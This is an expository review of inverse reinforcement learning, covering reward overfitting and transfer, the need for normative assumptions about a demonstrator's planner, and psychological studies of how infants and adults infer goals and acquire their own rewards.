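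*BC-IRL* (behavioural cloning inverse reinforcement learning) illustrates this with a point moving on a plane towards a goal at the centre. Four demonstrations approached the goal from different corners. A useful reward would increase steadily towards the goal from every direction. AIRL, a leading maximum-entropy method that trains a network to distinguish the expert's states from the learner's, produced an X-shaped ridge of high reward along the demonstrated routes and uniformly low reward elsewhere. An agent that starts between the arms of the X gets almost no indication of which way to go.

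The proposed remedy instead optimises the reward so that a policy trained on it matches the expert. In an inner loop, a policy learns by trial and error from the current reward. In an outer loop, the method compares the policy's actions with the expert's, calculates how a small change in the reward would have changed what the policy learned, and adjusts the reward for the next policy accordingly. Because the policy explores while it learns, the reward has to guide it back from places the expert never visited. On the plane, this produced a bowl-shaped reward centred on the goal.

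To test transfer, the researchers discarded the trained policies, kept the rewards, and trained new policies from starting points that did not overlap with the old ones. After 5 million steps of training, the average squared distance from the goal was 0.04 for BC-IRL, 0.53 for AIRL, and 0.36 for another maximum-entropy method that calculated its objective exactly. The last result suggests that approximations in AIRL are not the only cause of the problem. These figures are imprecise, however, because each method had only three runs and the standard errors for the two maximum-entropy methods were larger than their averages.

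With three times as much practice, the AIRL agents also reached the goal, getting within a distance of 0.08. Their reward peaked near the right place, because every demonstration had ended there, but it did little to help them find that place. Overfitting slowed learning here but did not send the agents after the wrong goal. In the walker's case, by contrast, a robot with the wrong reward would choose the wrong path however long it practised.

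A harder test used a simulated robot arm with seven joints, which had to bring its hand within 10 centimetres of a target. The methods learned from 100 demonstrations with targets inside a cube 20 centimetres wide. The researchers then drew targets from larger cubes, up to about 21 times the original volume. The table gives the success rates for a new policy trained on the learned reward and for a policy transferred without further training.

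| Width of the target cube | New policy, BC-IRL reward | New policy, AIRL reward | Transferred AIRL policy | Behavioural cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 cm | 100% | 96% | 89% | 86% |
| 40 cm | 100% | 94% | 57% | 56% |
| 55 cm | 76% | 34% | 38% | 35% |

In the original cube, BC-IRL had succeeded 100% of the time and AIRL 96%, so testing the methods only where they had trained would have hidden almost all of the difference between them. The results also partly support Ng and Russell's claim that rewards transfer better than policies. The supposedly overfitted AIRL reward was far more useful than a transferred policy at 40 centimetres, but this advantage had disappeared at 55 centimetres. The comparison somewhat favours rewards, because the new policies could be trained in the new setting and the transferred ones could not. Still, it suggests that a reward learned by a standard method can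 remain useful a moderate distance beyond its demonstrations before it fails.

The third task, in which three robot fingers each had to reach a target after a single demonstration, provides weaker evidence. BC-IRL ended about half as far from the targets as AIRL when the starting positions changed, but it had already been closer by nearly the same margin in the original setting, so the gap shows little about transfer.

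All of these tasks involve reaching a target in simulation, and the tests changed the starting points and targets but not the physics. BC-IRL still learns from expert demonstrations, since its outer loop treats the expert's actions as correct. Its remedy for overfitting also does not resolve ambiguity between rewards. A reward that favours trees and one that penalises mud could each lead a policy to the walker's usual route in the original park, so comparing actions there would not distinguish them.

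### Separating what people want from how they plan

The remedies so far assume that the machine knows how the demonstrator chooses. The process that turns a reward function into behaviour, including any errors and biases, is called a planner. The walker's planner is the Boltzmann formula with β = 0.5. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Mindermann and Armstrong consider a machine that must infer both the planner and the reward. Langley and colleagues used the proof in that paper to argue that people must bring assumptions of their own.

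Write the planner as p, the reward as R and the observed policy as π. The machine is looking for a pair that satisfies:

p(R) = π

Any reward can be part of such a pair, because one possible planner ignores the reward and always produces π. That planner is far-fetched, but a more troubling possibility is that the walker has exactly the opposite tastes and plans backwards. Suppose he gains 1 for every step and 3 for every muddy square, so the short path is worth +10 and the long one +8, but he tends to choose whatever is worse for him (β = −0.5). He then takes the long path with probability 0.73, exactly like the walker who dislikes mud and plans sensibly. The two minus signs cancel in every park, so following him to a second park cannot distinguish the two explanations, although it was enough to tell mud from trees. A robot that accepted the negated reward and maximised it competently would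 take him on the longest and muddiest route it could find.

Mindermann and Armstrong use a result by Everitt and colleagues to show what can happen when a machine assumes nothing about the planner. Whatever policy the machine adopts, some reward fits everything it has seen but makes its loss at least half the largest possible loss.

Occam's razor, the principle of choosing the simplest pair, gives little reason to prefer a sensible walker who dislikes mud over one who loves mud and gets everything backwards, even though the sensible walker seems simpler. Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. By this measure, the two walkers are almost equally simple, because adding two minus signs to a program for one turns it into a program for the other.

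They also identify three degenerate pairs. The walker might want nothing and act as he does regardless. He might want, at each moment, to do exactly what he does. Or he might hate exactly what he does and always choose what he hates most. Each pair can be written by adding a few lines to a program that reproduces his behaviour. No pair can be much simpler, because any pair that explains the behaviour must contain enough information to reproduce it. A preference for simplicity therefore cannot exclude the degenerate pairs.

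It is less certain whether a preference for simplicity would actively favour them over a sensible account. Mindermann and Armstrong conjecture that it would, reasoning that a sensible account has to specify the size of every bias. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of the planner would need numbers for effects like these. It would also have to settle what counts as a mistake, though views on this differ between cultures and people even change their own minds.

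The argument also depends on choosing a "reasonable" programming language, since in a contrived one the sensible pair could have the shortest program. In addition, machine learning seldom uses Kolmogorov complexity directly, relying instead on regularisation, which covers various penalties that discourage complicated solutions. Rohin Shah, introducing a shorter version of the argument by Armstrong, notes that the proof does not clearly extend to these techniques, though he thinks it suggests that they would fail too.

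Knowing how an agent works inside does not necessarily help us infer its reward function. Armstrong describes a simple machine that presses one button until an outsider presses a switch, after which it presses a second button instead. The machine might want to press the first button, and the switch overrides its wishes, as coercive brain surgery might. It might want to press the second button, and the switch frees it from a constraint. Or the switch might change what it wants. The description of the machine is complete, yet it is consistent with all three interpretations.

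Christiano reaches a similar conclusion less formally. He imagines a machine with unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any possible series of observations, and argues that nobody knows how to get from the table to what the person wants. More accurate prediction does not help, because a perfect prediction of someone's behaviour reproduces their mistakes. To do better than the person, the machine needs an account of which parts of the behaviour are mistakes, which Christiano considers the main part of the problem. He accepts that simple assumptions about error have been good enough in narrow domains, and thinks they may be enough for driving from one place to another but probably not for designing a city.

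Mindermann and Armstrong call the missing ingredients normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about the reward or the planner that no observation of behaviour can establish. One example is that people do not systematically pursue the opposite of what they want. The result matters less in practice because every working IRL method already makes some assumption of this kind. A positive β, for instance, rules out the backward walker. The result shows that such assumptions are necessary, but not how accurate they need to be.

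### When the assumed planner is wrong

Steinhardt and Evans examine what happens when an IRL method is based on an inaccurate assumption about the demonstrator. They call this a misspecified model, meaning that none of the explanations available to the method is the true one. The inaccurate assumption doesn't have to be about a psychological bias.

The method may make wrong assumptions about what the person can do. If the muddy path begins with a stile that the walker cannot climb, a method that doesn't account for this will infer that he dislikes mud. It may also make wrong assumptions about what the person knows. In an example from Steinhardt and Evans, someone walks to a café that has already closed. A method that assumes the person knew it was closed has to explain the trip in some other way, such as by a fondness for walking. If the café later extended its opening hours, the method would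 not predict the person buying a drink there.

Procrastination is one example. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task. The work itself has a reward of −1, and the reward for finishing shrinks very slightly each day. A perfectly rational person would do the task on the first day or never. Steinhardt and Evans gave two Bayesian models her choices, one day at a time, to infer how much she valued finishing. One model assumed that she planned optimally apart from random slips. After she had put the task off for six days, this model assigned a very high probability to her not caring about finishing. Alice then did the work on the last possible day. The model treated all her choices as noise, and its estimate returned to roughly where it had started. The other model allowed for hyperbolic discounting (a tendency to give disproportionate weight to immediate rewards, both positive and negative)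 and never assigned a high probability to her not caring.

Wrong assumptions can persist because they hardly affect predictions in familiar situations. Suppose someone does boring work for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which they enjoy boring work predicts their behaviour correctly 99% of the time. A model that includes the goal could be right every time, but a few small errors about how the work serves the goal would bring it below 99%. A method that selects for accurate prediction may therefore choose the wrong explanation. If someone else achieved the goal on day 50, the person would presumably stop working, but a robot acting on the inferred reward would arrange for more boring work.

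Steinhardt and Evans consider the objection that real behaviour contains details that a correct account of a person's goal would predict better. The way a student works, for instance, might show that they are preparing for an exam. Steinhardt and Evans think this is reasonable but not guaranteed, because an account closer to the underlying mechanism does not always predict better. They note that in language modelling, models that treated text as a sequence of words had predicted it better than models built on the tree structures of linguistic theory.

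The available data can also make long-term goals harder to infer. Ideally, it would follow the same person for a long time, but internet services often have short records of many people, or long records of only what people do online. Such a service might record a student reading course notes every day but miss the exam they passed and the internship that followed.

### Learning a demonstrator's biases

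Allowing for hyperbolic discounting helped with Alice because Steinhardt and Evans knew which bias to include. Psychologists have described many other biases, and an engineer cannot expect to list them all. In a 2019 paper, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues therefore asked whether a machine could learn the biases from behaviour. Shah explained the method in an interview with Filan.

They replaced the fixed planner with a neural network that produces a policy from a reward function and a description of the environment. The network's design imitates value iteration, a standard algorithm for calculating optimal policies, but the network can learn to reproduce systematic mistakes. The demonstrators were simulated people with known biases in small grid worlds, so the researchers could compare the inferred rewards with the true ones.

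Training the planner and the reward together only to match the behaviour failed, as Mindermann and Armstrong's result would suggest. The learned planner and reward reproduced the behaviour, but an agent that maximised the inferred reward earned about zero true reward on average. Maximising a randomly chosen reward would have earned the same, because the true rewards were roughly symmetric around zero.

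Shah and his co-authors then tried two ways of adding information. In one, they gave the machine the true rewards for half of the tasks. It learned the planner from those tasks, then kept the planner fixed while inferring the rewards for the rest. Shah called this unrealistic, since it requires knowing what people want in many situations. Filan suggested that experimenters could sometimes meet this requirement by paying participants in lottery tickets, because two tickets give exactly twice the chance of winning as one.

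The other approach assumed that the demonstrator was close to optimal. The researchers first trained the planner to imitate optimal policies, then let it change to fit the human demonstrations, hoping it would pick up the demonstrator's biases without drifting too far from optimal planning. Shah said this seemed to work reasonably well. Mindermann and Armstrong called an anonymous submission with the same design a promising first try.

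Both approaches also assume that the demonstrator uses the same planner in similar environments. Shah admitted he could not define precisely what counts as the same planner, since a planner could contain a separate rule for every environment. In practice, the researchers used one network for all environments and relied on neural networks' tendency to learn simple patterns.

The machine therefore needed normative assumptions to learn the biases, though weaker ones than a complete list of human errors. By the time of the interview, Shah had become more sympathetic to the ordinary Boltzmann model, which assumes only that people are more likely to choose better actions. He still expected it to mistake systematic errors for preferences, because it treats all errors as random.

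If the planner starts out nearly optimal, the machine is unlikely to infer the backward walker, because the network would have to change a great deal to become perfectly bad at planning. Starting this way helps less with ordinary, consistent mistakes. Suppose the walker always takes the long path because he has never noticed the short one. The machine can explain this with a planner that overlooks short paths or a reward that penalises mud, and the mud explanation requires less change to the planner.

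## How much must people see to infer what someone else wants?

People evidently assume something about how others plan, because nobody who watches the walker take the dry path concludes that he loves mud but always picks the route he likes less. Infants are good subjects for studying this assumption, because they have had little time to learn it from experience and nobody can explain other people's motives to them in words.

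Infants cannot answer questions, so psychologists measure how long infants look at events. An infant watches one kind of event several times and then sees two possible endings. Infants tend to look longer at an ending they did not expect. In a good experiment, the unexpected ending looks more like the earlier events than the expected ending does, so visual novelty alone cannot explain the longer looking.

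### Objects, places and reaches

*Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)*, by Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues, summarises the best-known experiment of this kind, Woodward's from 1998. Infants of 5 and 9 months watched a hand reach repeatedly for a ball on the left and ignore a bear on the right. The toys then changed places. The infants looked longer when the hand reached left for the bear than when it reached right for the ball, although the reach to the left was closer to what they had seen before. They had apparently expected the hand to go for the ball.

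The first phase of the experiment leaves the goal ambiguous, because wanting the ball and wanting to reach the left-hand side explain the movements equally well. The infants favoured the ball as the explanation without any evidence for it over the left-hand side, so they already had an inductive bias towards treating objects as goals.

Three-month-olds, who cannot yet reach for things themselves, do not seem to expect a person to keep reaching for the same object. *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches* (Woo et al., 2023) reviews earlier studies in which infants of that age looked equally long whether the person reached for the same object as before or a different one. After practising with velcro-covered "sticky mittens", which let them pick up toys, they expected the person to reach for the same object. One interpretation is that infants learn what reaching is for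 by doing it, in which case their own actions provide some of the information that demonstrations provide in IRL. However, the trained infants attributed the goal only to a person who wore the same mittens and touched the same toys.

In their own experiments, Woo and colleagues gave untrained three-month-olds more informative displays. Some infants saw a person reach for the same object as its location changed, and others saw her reach for the same location regardless of which object was there. Each group came to expect her to pursue the goal they had seen evidence for. Infants who did not yet assume that people want objects could still learn what one person wanted from a short series of reaches, as long as the scene changed between reaches. Seeing a second park similarly helped the observer infer what the walker wanted.

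### Efficiency and effort

In a 1995 experiment by Gergely and others, 12-month-olds saw a small circle jump over an obstacle to reach a big circle. After the experimenters removed the obstacle, the infants looked longer when the small circle still jumped than when it went straight across. Gergely and Csibra concluded that infants expect agents to reach their goals by the most efficient means available. Gandhi and colleagues list replications with people, puppets and geometric shapes.

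This expectation is an assumption about the planner. In terms of the earlier examples, infants assume that other agents have a positive and fairly large β, which rules out the backward walker. The assumption should also make inefficient agents hard to interpret, and it mostly does. If the small circle jumps from the start with nothing in its way, infants form no expectation about its later path. *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines* (Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues, 2023) cites an exception, in which infants expected a previously inefficient agent to move efficiently once a new obstacle appeared. On the whole, infants seem to rely on competent demonstrators, as standard IRL does.

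Infants can also use efficiency to estimate how much an agent values its goal. Liu, Ullman and colleagues (2017), in *Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions*, showed them an agent that would jump a low wall for one target but refused a medium one. For another target, it would jump the medium wall but refused a high one. If R is the reward of each target and c the cost of each jump, this behaviour implies:

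c(low) < R(first target) < c(medium) < R(second target) < c(high)

The second target must therefore be worth more to the agent. When the agent could later choose freely between the two, infants looked longer if it went to the first. The agent had reached both targets equally often, so the infants could not have worked out its preference by counting visits. The result also held when steeper ramps or wider gaps replaced the higher walls.

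Stojnić and colleagues repeated the object and efficiency tests with 11-month-olds, who watched simple shapes moving around a grid during Zoom calls. The infants looked longer at the unexpected ending of both tests, first in a small experiment and then in a larger, preregistered one. In the larger experiment, the object result barely reached statistical significance (p = 0.049), while the efficiency result was clearer (p = 0.008).

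### Failures, tastes and false beliefs

Nearly all the agents in these experiments succeed, and they take the direct route. The results show that infants need few demonstrations, but the agents are as expert as anyone at picking up a ball or jumping a wall, so it remains open whether infants can learn from bad demonstrations.

Meltzoff tested this more directly in *Understanding the intentions of others* (1995). Toddlers of 18 months watched an adult try and fail to do something with a toy, such as pull apart a small dumbbell, with one hand slipping off each time. When given the dumbbell, the toddlers pulled it apart about as often as those who had seen the adult succeed, and much more often than those who had seen no attempt. Copying the adult's movements would have produced more slipping. Toddlers were much less likely to pull the dumbbell apart after watching a mechanical device make similar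 slipping movements. However, Huang, Heyes and Charman (2002) reran the procedure and argued that toddlers could learn partly from having their attention drawn to the relevant parts of the object, without understanding what the adult intended.

The infants who pointed to the fallen marker likewise inferred a goal from behaviour that was failing to achieve it.

Toddlers can also learn what someone likes without seeing them do anything skilled. Repacholi and Gopnik (1997) had an adult taste crackers with disgust and raw broccoli with delight, then ask for some food. Although 18-month-olds preferred crackers themselves, they tended to offer her broccoli, whereas 14-month-olds offered crackers. The older children had inferred a preference opposite to their own from a couple of facial expressions.

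Children take longer to learn to allow for what a person does not know. According to Langley and colleagues, they begin to understand false beliefs at around 3 or 4, and this ability becomes fully stable only at 5 or 6. An infant would presumably do no better than a misspecified IRL method at explaining why someone walks to a café without knowing it has closed.

### Inverse planning in adults

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, proposed that adults infer goals with essentially the same calculation as Bayesian IRL. The observer has a mental model of how an agent with a given goal would plan, and runs it backwards. If the agent might also be mistaken about its surroundings, the observer has to infer goals and beliefs together:

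P(goal, belief | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal, belief) × P(goal, belief)

Participants watched an agent move through a simple maze with a few marked destinations. The animation paused at certain points so they could rate how likely each destination was to be the agent's goal. Seeing part of one path was often enough for them to clearly favour one goal. Predictions from the best versions of the model had correlations above 0.9 with the average ratings. Reviewers of *Neural computations underlying inverse reinforcement learning in the human brain* also described the model's predictions as very strong and accurate.

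Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017) applied the same idea to single choices in *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making*. Suppose Ann chooses a bag containing only a chocolate bar over a bag containing three other sweets, while Bob chooses a bag with all four over an empty one. Ann's choice is much stronger evidence of liking chocolate, because she gave up three sweets for it, while Bob gave up nothing and may have wanted one of the other sweets. People's judgements followed this logic, and an inverse model accounted for them better than rules that counted features of the choice.

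These results support Jara-Ettinger's view that human mind-reading can be formalised as IRL. They are weaker evidence about how little people need to see in ordinary life. The experimenters supplied a short list of possible goals, which reduces how much behaviour an observer needs to see. Two walks, for example, were enough to settle whether the walker minded mud. Outside the laboratory, the observer also has to think of the candidates. *Infinite ends from finite samples* (Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by using cues in the scene to suggest possible goals, which a Bayesian calculation then filters. A close match with average ratings also does not establish that each participant performs the calculation, since errors in individual judgements can cancel out.

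### Inferring a goal or copying the behaviour

An observer who copies a successful agent may do just as well as one who works out what the agent wants. An experiment can distinguish the two only if copying leads to the wrong answer.

In *Neural computations underlying inverse reinforcement learning in the human brain*, Collette and colleagues varied the tastes of the agents that participants watched at the slot machines. When an agent disliked what the participant liked, copying its choices would lead to the wrong food. Participants could still copy in reverse, by avoiding whatever the agent chose, but then their accuracy should fall equally for the best and worst machines and stay the same for the middle one. An inverse reinforcement learning model explained participants' choices better than imitation did, and it also better explained activity in part of the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex.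 Activity in this region, which is involved in thinking about other people, tracked how much the machines were worth to the agent, not to the participant. People can evidently calculate with someone else's reward function without adopting it.

The reviewers objected that the first draft had tested small, hand-picked regions of the brain, which makes false positives more likely. Collette and colleagues reran the analysis with a correction for the whole brain, and the main results held. The experiment has limited bearing on how people infer tastes, because participants had to infer which foods each machine dispensed. It shows people using the logic of IRL to learn about their surroundings from another agent's choices.

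*Interactive cognitive maps support flexible behavior under threat* (Wise, Charpentier and colleagues, 2023) tested more directly how people infer preferences. Participants steered a robot around a virtual landscape, collecting coins while a "blob monster" tried to eat it. The monster was drawn to either blue trees, red ground or the robot itself. Each game took place in a different landscape, but the monster's preference stayed the same.

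In the first experiment, 150 people predicted each of the monster's moves before seeing it. They did far better than chance and improved from game to game. After each game they also rated how strongly the monster was drawn to each of the three things, and 99.3% of them were more accurate than someone who had learned nothing. A model that predicted the monster's moves from its goal fitted their predictions better than models that learned which moves it tended to make. A mixture of the two kinds of model fitted best, with an average weight of 0.87 on goal inference.

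The goal-based model started with the monster's true preference, so this comparison shows that people predicted as if they knew the goal, but not how they inferred it. To study how they did, Wise and colleagues compared several IRL models with the participants' ratings. The best model, which tested hypotheses about the preference against the observed moves, explained very little of the variation in the ratings (adjusted R² = 0.09). The second-best scored −0.34, which is worse than predicting the average rating every time. A maximum-entropy method failed when the monster was pursuing the robot, because it assumed that the features of the landscape don't move. These fits are much weaker than those in the maze experiments, which is a reason not to treat inverse planning as a complete account of what people do.

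Participants could also act on what they inferred. In another experiment with 280 people, some knew that the monster liked trees and others had to find out by watching it. The two groups spent about the same amount of time collecting coins in a rich area that the monster was likely to avoid (p = 0.90 for the difference). People kept away more when the monster moved erratically.

The experiment gives good evidence that people carry an inferred preference into new surroundings, where rewards from standard IRL often fail. However, the participants had plenty of help, because Wise and colleagues told them that the monster pursued one of three features, which in effect gave them a list of three possible reward functions. In the first experiment, the monster also pursued its feature without a single mistake, so the participants were effectively watching expert demonstrations.

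### Inference from the traces people leave

People can sometimes infer a mental state without seeing any behaviour. In *Mental state inference from indirect evidence through Bayesian event reconstruction*, Lopez-Brau, Kwon and Jara-Ettinger give the examples of a chewed pencil, which suggests that its owner was anxious, and an open door, which suggests that somebody left in a hurry. In their account, the observer first reconstructs what the person probably did and then infers the mental state behind it. They report that a model built this way matches people's judgements better than one that links physical cues directly to mental states.

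The reconstruction adds one step to the Bayesian calculation. The observer doesn't know which path the person took, so they consider every possible path, weighted by its probability:

P(trace | reward) = Σ P(trace | path) × P(path | reward)

Suppose an observer finds the walker's boots clean by the door after a walk. Boots stay clean on 90% of walks along the dry path and 10% of walks along the muddy one. As before, the walker takes the dry path with probability 0.12 if he does not mind mud and 0.73 if he dislikes it. Clean boots then have a probability of 0.12 × 0.9 + 0.88 × 0.1 = 0.20 if he does not mind mud, and 0.73 × 0.9 + 0.27 × 0.1 = 0.68 if he dislikes it. Starting from even odds, the probability that he dislikes mud rises to 0.78. Seeing him take the dry path would have raised it to 0.86, so the clean boots provide most of the same information.

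The visitor to the house of cards makes a similar inference, as does Lindner and Shah's algorithm. These are the best cases for the argument from human learning on the strictest reading of "without demonstrations". But the inference still depends on knowing how people behave, so someone who had never seen a person walk through mud could not learn much from a pair of boots.

### Infants and neural networks on the same test

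Gandhi and colleagues designed the Baby Intuitions Benchmark so that infants and machines could take the same test. It contains short animations of shapes moving around a grid. Each task begins with eight videos in which an agent behaves consistently, followed by an expected and an unexpected ending. Researchers measure how long infants look at each ending, and for a neural network they use prediction error instead.

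Stojnić and colleagues gave six tasks to 11-month-olds (47 to 49 infants per task) and to three neural networks. The networks had first trained on thousands of simpler animations and learned to predict those well.

| What the agent does at the end | 11-month-olds | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| Goes to a new object after the objects swap places | Looked longer | One expected the old place, the others neither the place nor the object |
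| Takes a roundabout route after always being efficient | Looked longer | More surprised than the infants |
| Goes to a new object, compared with a new agent doing so | No clear difference | No difference |
| Goes to a new object when its usual one is within reach, compared with when it is blocked | No clear difference | One showed a difference, probably for an unrelated reason |
| Continues to be inefficient in a new layout | No clear difference | No expectation of efficiency |
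| Fetches a key that it no longer needs | No clear difference | Surprised only when the barrier had gone completely |

The networks clearly lacked the infants' expectation that agents pursue objects, but the rest of the comparison favours infants less than it may seem. Stojnić and colleagues conclude that infants expect even inefficient agents to become efficient, but the infants showed no significant effect on that task. The conclusion is based on finding no significant difference between that task and the efficient-agent task, which is weak support. An imaginary observer with no surprise at any ending was closer to the infants on a measure of overall similarity (an error of 0.143) than any of the networks (0.297 to 0.492), partly because the infants had no clear reaction to four of the six tasks. Some of those null results may come from the animations. For example, the infants had never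 handled the key, and earlier studies suggest that infants need experience with a tool to understand it.

Stojnić and colleagues also did not compare infants with IRL, because IRL needs to act in the environment, whereas an infant only watches. Their networks predicted the agent's next movement or the next video frame, which is closer to behavioural cloning than to IRL.

Other models have done better. In *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2022), Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues reported near-perfect accuracy on most of the benchmark's tasks. Their model assumes from the start that agents have goals and plan to reach them, and it learns from the opening videos what a particular agent prefers and how efficiently that agent acts. In *Neural reasoning about agents' goals, preferences, and actions* (2024), Bortoletto, Shi and Bulling set new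 records on three of the benchmark's five original tasks with a neural network that represents the agent and objects as a graph. The three earlier networks therefore failed because of their designs and training, not because machines in general can't do these tasks.

### Where the 32 million examples come from

Jara-Ettinger compares infants with ToMnet, a neural network that Rabinowitz and colleagues describe in *Machine Theory of Mind* (2018). ToMnet learns from the behaviour of artificial agents in small grid worlds to predict what they will do next. In the main experiments on goals, each agent had its own fixed preferences among four objects. The network was given some of the agent's past behaviour and had to predict its behaviour in a new grid.

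The figure is arithmetically correct. Rabinowitz and colleagues trained the network on 2 million batches of 16 examples, or 32 million examples. That is about 175,000 a day over an infant's first six months, or nearly five a second if the infant is awake for ten hours a day.

However, the network may have needed far fewer than the 32 million examples the researchers used. They chose "sensible-looking values" for their settings and did not try to optimise them. They also never gave the network a test used with infants, so the claim that it matched a six-month-old is a loose comparison.

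"Labelled" needs even more qualification, because nobody told ToMnet what an agent's rewards were. It was trained to predict what the agent went on to do, such as its next move and the object it finally took. Even when the next move was the only target, the agents' preferences became easy to read from the network's internal summary of each agent. An infant gets this kind of label by continuing to watch. If it sees a hand move towards a cup, it sees in the next second whether the hand picks the cup up. An infant doesn't see 175,000 separate episodes a day, but several small predictions a second may not be an unreasonable number for a child watching people move about.

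After ToMnet had learned to infer goals in general, it could infer a new agent's preference from a single trajectory. If the agent had gone out of its way for a distant object, the network predicted that it would seek the same object again. If the agent had taken the nearest object, the prediction was less confident. Liu's ten-month-olds drew a similar inference from the height of a wall. One human observation should therefore be compared with one trajectory shown to a trained network. By that comparison, the human advantage largely disappears, at least in a world as simple as ToMnet's.

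Infants may still learn the general skill from much less. Treger and Ullman (2025), in *From Infants to AI*, argue that infants acquire many early concepts with little or no supervision and from relatively few examples compared with current networks. Nobody knows how few, because researchers cannot raise a child while restricting the behaviour it sees. Language models can partly substitute for children in such experiments. *BabyReasoningBench* (2026) adapts classic tasks from developmental psychology for models trained on input roughly like children's, so that researchers can vary the input and see which abilities remain.

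The difference in the kind of behaviour is easier to establish. An IRL engineer collects recordings of a skilled person doing one task with one goal. A child sees people pick things up, lose them, change their minds and get interrupted, and nobody sorts these episodes by goal. Many of the individual movements are efficient, and infants depend on that, but the longer activities they form are often clumsy or unfinished. By 18 months, children can also infer what someone wants from some failed attempts.

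Some of the behaviour children see is expert and chosen to teach them. Gweon, Fan and Kim (2023), in *Socially intelligent machines that learn from humans and help humans learn*, describe experiments in which a teacher who knows a complicated toy well demonstrates just one of its functions. Children conclude that the toy has no others and explore it less than they do when the teacher is new to the toy or stops partway through. They learn more from the demonstration because they consider why the teacher chose it. But such lessons make up a small part of the behaviour people see, and people can also infer what others want from the rest.

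## How do people come to want things through their own experience?

The toddlers who worked out that an adult liked broccoli still preferred crackers themselves, so people's own ends must come from something other than learning what others like. According to Rigoli (2025), in *On the origin of the reward function*, researchers have rarely asked directly where these ends come from. Most theories of decision-making take the reward function as given. Rigoli divides its contents into innate incentives, which people evolved to treat as ends, and acquired incentives, which start out neutral and become ends through learning.

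### Bodily needs, company and curiosity

Newborns suck eagerly at sugar water and grimace at bitter tastes before they have had much chance to learn about either. The best-known explanation of such wants is the psychologist Clark Hull's drive theory. In this theory, a bodily deficit, such as a lack of food, produces a drive, and whatever reduces the drive is rewarding.

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, gave this idea a mathematical form. The body has a set point for each vital quantity, such as temperature or blood sugar, and the drive grows with the distance from the set points. Reward is the fall in drive:

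reward = drive before − drive after

Suppose the drive is the square of the deficit. A portion of food that cuts the deficit from 4 units to 3 then gives a reward of 16 − 9 = 7. The same portion gives a reward of only 1 when it cuts the deficit from 1 unit to 0, and −1 when the person is already full. Keramati and Gutkin also showed that an agent maximising this reward keeps its body near the set points over time, provided later rewards count for less. If later rewards counted equally, the rises and falls in drive would cancel out, as the gains and losses did in potential shaping, and the agent would have no reason to eat sooner rather than later.

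Animals have to learn some of what they want from experience. In an experiment by Balleine that Rigoli describes, hungry rats learned to press a lever for food. Some of the rats then ate their fill, and all of them returned to the lever, which no longer delivered anything. The full rats pressed as often as the hungry ones. They had only ever eaten this food when hungry, and apparently did not know it would be worth little to them when full. When the lever delivered food again, the full rats tried it a few times and stopped.

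Drive reduction cannot explain everything that animals want. Singh, Lewis and colleagues describe several exceptions in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*. Under certain conditions, hungry rats explore an unfamiliar space instead of eating, and they will cross an electrified grid to reach one. Monkeys press a bar to look out of a window, and work for hours on mechanical puzzles without any reward. Singh and colleagues give two reasons to reject the explanation, which a follower of Hull could offer, that exploring became appealing because it had led to food. Children begin to explore very soon after birth, which leaves little time to learn such an association. Appeal learned this way also fades unless the original reward keeps turning up, whereas animals go on exploring without it.

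People also seem to want company for its own sake, without having to learn to. Psychologists have proposed long lists of innate motives, most famously Maslow's hierarchy, which runs from physiological needs up to the fulfilment of one's talents. Besides bodily motives, Rigoli finds good evidence only for curiosity and social motives. In every culture researchers have investigated, very young children spontaneously help others and seek closeness, shared attention and joint activity with adults.

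By the time children can help, however, they have spent many months with adults who feed and comfort them, so they might have learned to value company because it came with food. Harlow tested a version of this explanation with infant monkeys in *The Nature of Love* (1958). Each monkey had two artificial mothers, one of bare wire and one covered in cloth. The monkeys spent most of their time clinging to the cloth mother, even when only the wire one gave milk. This is good evidence that young monkeys value contact for its own sake, though clinging is quite different from the helping that children do.

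Rigoli is less sure about curiosity and suggests that it might count as acquired. A child values a new toy because it is new, and values it less as it becomes familiar, so evolution cannot have fixed that toy's value. But this is compatible with an innate taste for novelty, which each new toy satisfies for a while.

### Evolution as a search for a reward function

Exploration and play contribute to survival only indirectly, so it is not obvious why evolution would have made them rewarding in themselves. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, answer by treating evolution as a search. Each candidate reward function goes to an agent that learns by trial and error over one lifetime, in an environment drawn at random. The agent tries to maximise its reward. Its fitness is a separate number that it never sees, such as how many offspring it has. The best reward function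 is then:

r* = the reward function r that maximises the average fitness of agents that learn from r

In one simulation, an agent lived for 75,000 steps on a grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness rose by 1 for each step it was not hungry. Drinking added nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. After a drink, the agent had a 10% chance of becoming thirsty again at each step. The positions of the food and water changed between lifetimes.

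Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions. Many did better than the obvious ones, which rewarded only what raised fitness and so ignored thirst. Every function that did better penalised the agent for being thirsty. The best gave a hungry agent −0.05 per step if it was also thirsty and −0.01 if it was not, a thirst penalty of 0.04. A much larger penalty worked less well, because the agent prioritised drinking so heavily that it seldom ate.

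Singh and colleagues explain in the later paper that an agent rewarded only for eating would eventually discover that water is a means to food, given unlimited time, stable surroundings and a good enough learning algorithm. A lifetime is too short for this, so an agent does better if it cares about water from the start. On this account, the best reward function depends on the limitations of the agent that learns from it.

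Singh and colleagues used another simulation to show how curiosity could arise in the same way. A simulated bird looked for worms at the ends of three corridors. It could not see a worm until it reached the end of that corridor, and after each meal a new worm appeared at the end of one of the other corridors. The bird mistakenly planned as though its current surroundings contained all the information it needed. The table gives the average number of worms eaten in 10,000 steps.

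| What the bird's reward depends on | Worms eaten |
|---|---|
| Eating only | 1.1 |
| Nothing (it moves at random) | 60.5 |
| Eating, and doing whatever it has not done recently | 408.7 |

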